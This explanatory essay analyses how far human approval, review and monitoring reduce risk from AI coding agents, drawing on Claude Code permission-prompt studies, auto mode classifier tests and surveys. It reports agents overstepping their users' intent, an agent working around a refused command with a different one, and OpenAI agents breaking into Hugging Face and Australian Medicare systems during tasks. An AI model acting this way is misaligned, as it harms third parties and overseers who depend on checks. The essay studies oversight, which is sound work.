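Someone working with a coding agent has to judge commands one at a time in the middle of a task, unlike a clerk checking a legal brief, who can set it aside and look up each case. An approved command also takes effect at once. But the agent stops and waits for an answer, so how much this oversight can count as risk reduction depends mostly on whether people notice dangerous commands and judge them correctly.

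### What the user sees and what approval releases

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user's permission before running some commands. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent's model chooses a next step, such as a shell command, which is a line of text that makes the computer run a program. If the user's settings neither allow nor forbid that command, the agent pauses and shows it to the user, who can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and ask not to see such prompts again. Once the user approves, the command runs, and the model uses the result to choose the next step.

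In the mode that relies on these prompts, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. It does not ask before reading files in its working folder, so even in this mode it can read a file of passwords there without the user's approval.

The permission prompt shows the command but not what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and attributes 31 of them partly to permission prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

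An agent may also get around a refusal by trying a different command. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend that agents let users say whether they are refusing a single action or a whole approach.

### Why a prompt is a poor alarm

An alarm in a well-run plant is rare and means that a measurement has left its normal range. In Bridges and Clark's example of the hot chemical tank, the alarm sounds about twice a year. A permission prompt, by contrast, appears because a command is of a type that needs approval, whether or not anything is wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from these prompts.

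Suppose a user answers 100 permission prompts a day, and one in 10,000 is for a dangerous command. The user will see a dangerous command about once every 100 working days and will be right to approve the other 9,999. Few plant analysts would count an operator's response to an alarm as risk reduction if the alarm rang 10,000 times for every real emergency.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be true, but the rate alone isn't enough evidence, because in the example above a user who never made a mistake would approve 99.99% of prompts. Testing whether people stop dangerous commands requires showing them dangerous commands.

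### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic used a research vendor to test whether users stop dangerous actions when an agent asks permission, and published the results in August 2026. The vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

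Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command and 910 approved it. Testers did worse the more prompts they had already answered.

| | Dangerous commands refused | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| All testers | 13.6% | 1.16 |
| Early in a session | About 17% | 1.20 |
| After 50 or more prompts | About 5% | 1.05 |
| Success rate behind the usual credit for a plant operator | 90% | 10 |

A factor of 1.16 is very small. An agent that would otherwise cause an accident once a year would, with these approvals, cause one about every 14 months. To reach a factor of 10, at least 948 of the testers would have had to refuse. The sample is too large for chance to explain the shortfall, since the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 12% to 16%.

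After 50 prompts, the testers refused only 5% of dangerous commands, and even that figure may overstate how well they recognized danger. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all prompts in ordinary work, and nearly all of those prompts are presumably harmless. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones by that point.

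Plant operators in the drills that Bridges and Clark report did far better than Anthropic's testers. But the operators had a card telling them which alarm had sounded, while the testers had to notice the danger themselves in a prompt that looked like the others.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because a low catch rate for humans supports the decision it announced with the experiment, which was to replace permission prompts with an automated check as the default. An outside vendor collected the data, but the announcement does not include the dangerous commands, the testers' instructions or their programming experience, so readers cannot check Anthropic's claim that the danger was clear to the testers.

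The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the project. Some may have assumed, correctly, that the researchers would not let them do any damage. Swain and Guttmann expected people to check far more reliably when their own safety depended on it. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual. The effect of having nothing to lose seems likely to be larger, so real users may well stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Even if people were four times as likely to refuse a dangerous command on their own computers, though, they would stop only 54% of them, reducing the number that run by a factor of 2.2.

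The decline over a session is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. People who click through prompts without reading reach the fiftieth sooner, so part of the decline could be due to who was still answering prompts by then. Fatigue is still a plausible explanation, and a third of the developers Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

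Finally, the experiment tested only one kind of prompt, a clearly dangerous command that the user could read. It does not show how often people would stop a harmless-looking command that runs a destructive script, though there is little reason to expect them to do better. It also does not show how they would respond to a request in plain language.

### When the request is in plain language

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such requests in a preregistered study without company funding. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of the assistant's 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and the other seven went beyond them, such as posting publicly that the user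 was travelling.

This group blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far, a factor of about 2.5, while allowing 94% of the necessary ones. So they were clearly telling the two apart. Their results varied a good deal by action:

| Action beyond the user's request | Participants who blocked it |
|---|---|
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 79% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 68% |
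| Add $12 travel insurance | 65% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 65% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 65% |
| Read private messages | 65% |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 12% |

Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since most people would probably not mind an assistant calling the airport unasked. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68%, a risk reduction factor of 3.1. Even for the public post, which participants blocked most often, the factor is only about 5.

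The conditions were also favourable to oversight. Every prompt described the action in ordinary words, including any amount of money or recipient. There were only 18 prompts, too few for much fatigue, and 39% of them were for actions that went too far, which is more than people would tolerate from a real assistant. But the participants had nothing at stake, and they spent about eight seconds on each action.

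People still allowed many excessive actions when they saw fewer harmless requests. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight of the necessary actions itself and passed the other ten actions to the participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked the excessive actions only 53.9% of the time. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They mostly chose to be asked each time, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. In 56 of the cases where participants were asked about an excessive action, they had said before the task that the assistant should never do such a thing, but they approved it anyway in 24 of them.

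All three groups reported a high sense of control, so an organisation that asks its users whether they feel in control of an agent will learn little about how many harmful actions those users stop.

### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

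If these answers are accurate, developers probably stop visibly destructive commands much more often than Anthropic's testers did. One interviewee recalled questioning an agent's request to delete the whole C drive. But people tend to overestimate their own diligence, and a developer who usually reads carefully may not be doing so when a dangerous command arrives.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. They found that 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or connected tools, at 36%.

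Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance, so an employer cannot assume that a developer who reviews code carefully also reads permission prompts.

Developers who knew about the risks reported being less careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how readily they approve actions. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six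 of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what an agent has changed, approved destructive commands and requests for sensitive data less often. This may be because more cautious people tend to read diffs. The pattern is also consistent with the finding that reviewers of dictated notes did better when they could compare the text with the recording.

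Neither survey measures how often people catch dangerous actions, because the researchers did not observe what people approved or whether it was dangerous. But many working developers in the surveys describe much the same behaviour on their own projects, which makes it hard to dismiss Anthropic's result as peculiar to paid testers.

### The classifier that replaced the prompt

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), which reduced the number that got through by a factor of about 9. The share it blocked did not fall as sessions got longer.

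The classifier's results depend heavily on the test cases. In March, Anthropic tried it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, so the risk-reduction factor could be anywhere from about 3 to 11. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change may not be agreeing to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

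| Test of the classifier | Dangerous actions missed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases, March 2026 | 17% | 5.8 |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, March 2026 | 5.7% | 18 |
| 1,053 commands shown to testers, August 2026 | 11% | 9 |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | 14 |
| Outside testing | Up to 81% | 1.2 |

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to find weaknesses, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. The last row comes from *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), which also reports that 36.8% of actions in that testing fell outside the classifier's scope. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it let the agent edit files inside the project folder without a classifier check, because developers can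 usually undo such edits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) also stress-tested auto mode, using prompts that Yan describes as deliberately ambiguous. Such prompts are harder than ordinary work, but the test is still a good reason not to treat 89% as the rate for every kind of danger.

A catch rate also means little without the false alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked every action would catch every dangerous one. In March, a fast first filter missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check on the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted a drop in the risk reduction factor from about 15 to 6 so that developers would tolerate the system. It has not published a false alarm rate for the August comparison.

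Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison measures actual harm more directly, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if a block by the classifier made a session more likely to be flagged, the auto mode group would contain more sessions in which nothing bad had happened, and its percentage would be misleadingly low.

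The classifier is a technical safeguard, so whatever its true factor is, an analyst should list it separately, with its own evidence, and credit none of it to human oversight. Suppose a company claimed a factor of 10 because its developers approve every command, and then switched to auto mode. If Anthropic's figures hold for its work, human approval had reduced risk by a factor of only 1.16, not 10, and the switch made the company much safer by raising the factor to about 9. Human approval contributes even less after the switch, because most commands no longer reach a person. The company also can't multiply a human factor by the classifier's, because the two may miss the same commands.

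People still have a small role in auto mode. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval. These prompts are rarer than the old ones and signal that something may be wrong, so they are more like a plant alarm. People might answer them more carefully, but neither Anthropic's experiment nor the surveys tested this, and Yan's second group gives some reason to doubt it.

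### The change of default

Until 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of every file change and shell command unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the classifier as an option in March and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, while large organisations and API users still had to opt in. In late October, it began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

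Anthropic's current documentation describes auto mode as the default mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code, no longer limited to certain plans. Users and administrators can still choose manual approval. By default, a few actions are never approved automatically, including recognised commands to delete critical folders. Some users had already switched off most prompts.

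Salerno and colleagues cite a comparison of five commercial agents which found that users often have to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions they cannot easily inspect. Anthropic's experiment compares those two options with each other, but not with running the agent in an isolated copy of the project.

### Where users do push back

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to take a single action, so they are willing to say no to an agent. They receive a plan once, in ordinary language, and can judge from their own knowledge whether it is what they wanted.

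The 39% doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous plans, because nobody has reported how many of the plans were dangerous. People may reject a plan because it is too complicated or because they have changed their minds. Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that reasons other than danger are common. Asked why they intervened in an agent's work, 65% of developers said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

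Reviewing plans would also miss many of the cases that worry Anthropic most. In one example adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A plan to "delete old branches" would have looked fine. The user could have caught the mistake only if the plan had listed the branches or someone had checked the command.

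Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In March it said that auto mode was not a replacement for careful review of these changes, and that someone who carefully checked every action might lose protection by switching to it. Some of the 52 cases in its test existed only because an employee had refused the action, so people catch some dangerous commands in ordinary work.

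This advice is consistent with the experiment if careful review differs from answering dozens of prompts in an afternoon. Swain and Guttmann expected a special one-off check to miss about one error in 20. An engineer who expects one risky database change, knows what it should do and reads the command before it runs is doing something closer to that kind of check. However, the estimate comes from nuclear plants, and Anthropic has published no catch rate for engineers who review production changes this way. A company that wants to count such reviews as risk reduction would have to plant faulty changes among the real ones and measure how many its engineers stop.

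## Outputs and actions that no human sees in time

An engineer who carefully reviews changes to production systems can stop only the changes she sees before they take effect. Her skill makes no difference to changes that an AI agent makes without asking her, or that she reads about the next morning. An analyst can work out how much these gaps limit the risk reduction credited to her review, even without knowing how good a reviewer she is.

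### How coverage limits the credit

Suppose a reviewer never misses a fault but sees only a share *c* of the harmful outputs. The harm she prevents is then *c*, so:

**highest possible risk reduction factor = 1 / (1 − c)**

| Share of harmful outputs the reviewer sees | Factor if she catches all of them | Factor if she catches 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 |
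| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |

A reviewer who catches 90% of what she sees reaches a factor of 10 only if she sees every harmful output.

Many organisations check a random sample of their work. Suppose a company's chatbot writes 10,000 replies a day, ten of them harmful, and a reviewer reads a random 5% before they go out. The 500 replies she reads each day include an average of 0.5 harmful ones, and she catches 90% of those. She therefore stops about one harmful reply every two days, while about 19 others reach users in the same period. Her review reduces the number of harmful replies sent by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 1.05.

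The company could instead use software to pick out the 500 riskiest replies. If these include eight of the ten harmful ones, the same reviewer doing the same amount of reading stops 7.2 a day, which cuts the number that get through by a factor of 3.6. She may also read more carefully, since one in 63 of the replies she reads is now harmful, up from one in 1,000.

But most of that improvement comes from the software. If the company blocked all 500 replies, the factor would be 5 without any reviewer. The reviewer lets the 492 harmless ones go out, which is valuable to customers but does not reduce risk. The risk reduction credited to her also depends on how many harmful replies the software misses, in this case two, because nobody reviews them. The company can estimate that number only by sampling unflagged replies, and a sample of 500 a day would find a harmful one about every ten days. Random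 checks therefore prevent little harm directly, but a company that routes replies by risk needs them to measure its coverage.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a tool that an engineer built at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small model approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Vorwerck doesn't report what share of the dangerous actions were among the 10% that people saw, so it could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

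### How long agents run unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in more than 40%. If harmful actions are equally common in every session, permission prompts could reduce risk by a factor of at most about 5 for newer users and 2.5 for experienced ones, even if people answered every prompt correctly.

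The agent's uninterrupted stretches of work had a median length of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

Anthropic also looked at almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler, perhaps because approving every step is impractical when there are many. If humans saw 73% of actions, oversight could reduce risk by a factor of at most 3.7. Real coverage is probably lower, because the model that classified the actions sometimes found human involvement where there was none. A person can also be involved in a task without seeing a particular action before it takes effect.

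By the middle of 2026, many users had switched off much of their own oversight. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking for permission. Most of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

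With auto mode now the default, a person sees few actions before they run. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, says the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The engineer at Nuro once started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes waiting in the morning. He could read all three before anyone used them, so his coverage of the code could be 100%, but his coverage of the commands the agent ran overnight was zero, apart from any it stopped to ask about. A company that credits its engineers with reviewing "the agent's work" has to specify whether it means the code or the commands.

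### Whether stepping in can replace approval

Anthropic argues that oversight does not necessarily weaken when users stop approving every action, because what matters is "being in a position to intervene when it matters". As evidence, it notes that experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

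The first half of the argument, that approving every action adds little safety, is well supported, since paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The second half needs separate evidence, because users who approve carelessly may also watch carelessly.

The interruption rate measures how often people stop the agent, not how often they stop it when it is about to do harm, so it doesn't provide that evidence. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic doesn't list preventing damage among the common reasons. It also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release.

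To step in successfully, a user must see a sign of trouble before the harm becomes permanent. A command that deletes the wrong folder may appear for a moment in a long stream of text, and an agent that sends a confidential file to the wrong place may show nothing unusual. Plant analysts allow an operator at least several minutes, but a computer can delete a folder in less than a second.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a user looks at the agent's work every *T* minutes, and a harmful action becomes permanent *D* minutes after it starts. If the action is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance that the user looks in time is *D*/*T*, or 100% if *D* is longer than *T*. For a user who looks every 30 minutes, and who always recognises the problem and fixes it at once, the results are:

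| Time until the harm is permanent | Chance of looking in time | Highest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Almost 0% | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 10% | 1.1 |
| 15 minutes | 50% | 2 |
| 27 minutes | 90% | 10 |
| 30 minutes or more | 100% | No limit from timing |

To achieve a tenfold reduction in the risk of harm that becomes permanent in three minutes, the user would have to check about every three minutes and 20 seconds, which leaves little time for anything else.

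Running several agents at once makes it harder to see actions in time. The Nuro engineer usually has three or four sessions open, and Vorwerck quotes him as saying he checks in when he needs to. Someone watching one of four screens at a time can see at most a quarter of the actions as they happen. For immediate and permanent harm, that limits the risk reduction factor to 1.3, however alert the person is.

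When an agent stops to ask, the user can take as long as necessary to respond. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. For example, an agent that mistakes a request to tidy a folder for permission to empty it has no reason to ask.

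Anthropic concludes that rules should focus on whether people can effectively monitor and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. This criterion is sensible, but an organisation that relies on it should have to show that its people meet it. It could plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous action in a long session, as the researchers did with permission prompts, and measure how many users stop it and how quickly. Anthropic's study did not include such a test.

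### More code than people can review

Finished work can wait for a reviewer, but the reviewer may have far too much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set out to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before accepting it.

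The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Compared with early 2025, it produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Kind of review | Share of pull requests before | Share at the end | Highest possible factor before | Highest possible factor at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
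| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 9.1 | 3.1 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% | – | – |

The factors are correct only if harmful changes are as likely to miss review as any others. They would be higher if the company made sure people saw the riskiest changes. The second row also understates reviewers' attention, since a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to say about it.

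The shares imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because the total tripled while the unreviewed share went from 11% to 32%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, and found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. This suggests that coverage fell because of the volume of pull requests, not because reviewers placed special trust in AI-written code.

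The company saw no obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and incidents. Even if quality did hold up, that would not support crediting human reviewers with reducing risk, because automated review could have made up for the missing people, or the skipped reviews might not have been preventing much. The study covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI, so review may have changed less elsewhere.

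*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports a smaller change in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Outside a group of accounts that submit changes in bulk, people still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI use, though the gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally. For the bulk accounts, the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

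By June 2026, reviewers in these projects were also writing far fewer comments per thousand lines of code, at 46% of the early 2024 rate for ordinary pull requests and 36% for those with signs of AI use. Longer changes may explain part of the drop, but it is also consistent with people reading less closely. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight well before any of it is too difficult for experts to understand.

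A proposed comprehension audit would check whether anyone still understands the work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it at short notice. The meeting would last perhaps 90 minutes, and the team could not use AI to answer. Each important part of the design, code and process must have at least one team member who can explain it. The team would not have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team understands it. After repeated failures, the team would lose its right to release anything.

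The purpose of the audits is to detect a general loss of understanding. They would directly prevent very little harm, because auditors would examine only a small share of the work. If a team doesn't understand 25% of its projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the share is 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. If all 17 projects passed, that would show with 95% confidence only that people understand at least 84% of the projects.

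A good result would therefore support the claim that reviewers can judge the work they see, but it would not increase the share of work they see. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried the method at an AI company, and note that the few organisations able to do such audits mostly depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

### Two intrusions that people noticed late

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the agents' first known action to 9 July and their entry into Hugging Face's live systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that this was two days after Hugging Face detected the attack.

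OpenAI's staff recognised the attack later than Hugging Face's did. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, began investigating a breach of its own systems on 19 July, and realised on 20 July that the two were the same incident. That was 11 days after the agents' first known action and a week after Hugging Face had stopped them. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the investigation, likewise reports that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was contained. Because the target's staff stopped the attack, OpenAI could not count their response as oversight of its own agents.

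The other delay was much longer. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Event | Date in Australia | Days after the access |
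|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 88 |

OpenAI found the incident by looking back through billions of agent runs, far more than people could have watched in real time. It told the agency four weeks later, through an address for public tip-offs, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The agency's own systems had not detected the access either, and the prime minister wanted investigators to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, but if the agent had copied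 any, nobody could have undone that in August or September.

These two cases show that a company with a security team and full records of its agents' activity can still take days or weeks to notice a serious problem. An analyst who assumes that humans will respond promptly would therefore need evidence of how long detection takes. The cases don't show how often OpenAI's staff fail to stop an agent in time, because an agent stopped at once would probably never have made the news.

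After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that its systems would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and that work would pause automatically if the problem remained unresolved, according to CyberScoop. That would have been fast enough to help in July, when two days passed between the first known action and the entry into Hugging Face's live systems. But the alert only comes after a problem is detected, and in the Australian case most of the delay came before detection. The automatic pause is more dependable because it doesn't need a person to respond.

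### Actions that can wait or be undone

A late reviewer can still prevent lasting harm if someone can undo the action. If an agent deletes a folder that has a backup, the user may notice the next day and lose only a little time. Anthropic graded the harm in flagged Claude Code sessions from 0 to 10. Fully reversible actions on the user's own files, such as overwriting a scratch file, got the lowest grade. Deleting rows from a live database was a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code was a 10.

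The time available to correct an AI's action may depend on people the user doesn't control. Australia's cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user. The user hadn't approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. The gym's staff could perhaps have done so, but only if someone told them before the class began. Similarly, correcting a wrong dose in a patient's notes prevents harm only if a doctor does it before the patient takes the medicine.

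Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample of other companies' agents were irreversible. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but an analyst estimating risk needs the irreversible share of *harmful* actions. That share is probably much higher, because an action that is easy to undo is less likely to cause serious harm. If irreversible actions caused half of all serious harm, a person who reviewed everything the next day and undid every reversible mistake would only halve the risk.

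An organisation can also give people more time by delaying an action. Suppose an agent's outgoing emails wait for 30 minutes, and its user checks the queue every 30 minutes. In the simple model above, the delay raises the chance of looking in time from almost zero to 100%, although the user is no more skilled or attentive than before. How much harm the user prevents then depends on how well they notice and judge the bad emails. They also have to keep checking, because if nobody reads the queue, the delay only postpones the harm.

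Delays suit some actions better than others. An agent often needs the result of one command before it can choose the next, so holding every command for half an hour would make the agent useless. Other actions can usually wait because they come at the end of a task, such as sending a message, making a payment, publishing a file or permanently erasing a deleted folder.

Some users already set separate rules for actions that a later review could not repair. Vorwerck reports that a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and that engineers at Nuro block commands that delete whole folders. An engineer at Gusto, which makes business software, lets the agent run freely on most tasks but checks each action by hand when it works on live systems. These rules direct human attention to the actions that most need it, but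 they work only for actions someone has thought to list.

A pull request creates a delay by keeping new code out of the shared version until someone accepts it. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to a decision. Towards the end of their study, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. This shortened the queue, but no person had a chance to object to those changes before the code was accepted.

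## When the human is not independent of the hazard

Holding an action for human review gives the reviewer a chance to stop it, but they may still fail if whatever made the action harmful also affects their judgement. Engineers call this a common cause, meaning one fault that creates a hazard and disables the safeguard against it, or that disables two safeguards at once.

### How a shared cause limits the credit

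Suppose a cooling pump and the alarm that warns of its failure run on the same electricity supply, and power cuts cause half of the pump's failures. The alarm doesn't sound in a power cut, and the operator responds correctly to nine out of ten alarms that do sound. The operator therefore fails to respond correctly to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of pump failures, which gives a risk reduction factor of 1.8. An analyst who considered only the operator's response to alarms would credit a factor of 10.

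In general, let *s* be the share of hazardous events whose cause also defeats the safeguard, and *p* the chance that the safeguard fails in the other cases:

**chance that the safeguard fails = s + (1 − s) × p**

Even a perfect safeguard (*p* = 0) cannot reduce risk by more than a factor of 1/*s*. In the pump example that limit is 2, so better operator training would achieve very little until the alarm had a battery. The same formula applies to people who oversee general-purpose AI, but *s* is much harder to estimate when the shared cause is something like a user's intentions.

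### When the user intends the harm

A fraudster asks an AI agent to write to 1,000 pensioners, posing as their bank. The agent shows him every message before sending it. He understands each one, has as long as he likes to decide, and could stop it with one click. He approves them all because he wants the harm to happen, so his oversight does not count as risk reduction.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery among the harms that people already use AI to cause. It adds that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited, which leaves an analyst little basis for estimating *s*. How much oversight reduces risk depends heavily on *s*. If users catch 90% of the harm that doesn't come from deliberate misuse, their oversight reduces a product's total risk by a factor of 3.6 when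 misuse causes a fifth of the harm, but only 1.8 when it causes half.

The evidence on permission prompts does not cover misuse. The paid testers had no reason to want a dangerous command to run. When Anthropic compared real sessions with and without its classifier, it counted harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. The lower rate in auto mode is therefore evidence about accidents and overreach by the agent, and does not show whether auto mode helps stop malicious users.

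Oversight by someone other than the user can still count as risk reduction. A bank's fraud team and the staff of the company that runs the AI service do not share the fraudster's aims. But their oversight counts only if the user cannot switch it off. Anthropic designed its auto mode classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, even at the user's request. This protects a careless user from the agent. But a determined user can get around the rule by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand, so it does little to protect other people from that user.

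An independent reviewer also faces a harder task when the user is malicious. Unlike a failing pump, a fraudster can adapt to the review by rewording a request until it gets through. A reviewer who catches 90% of accidental errors may catch far fewer deliberate attempts to deceive her, so a company would have to test her against people who are trying to get past her.

### When the system influences its overseer

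Most users mean no harm, but they often rely on an AI system to help them judge its work. Suppose an agent asks for permission to delete a folder, explaining that it contains only temporary files. If the agent has misidentified the folder, the same mistake led to both the dangerous command and the reassuring explanation. A user who relies on the explanation adds no independent check.

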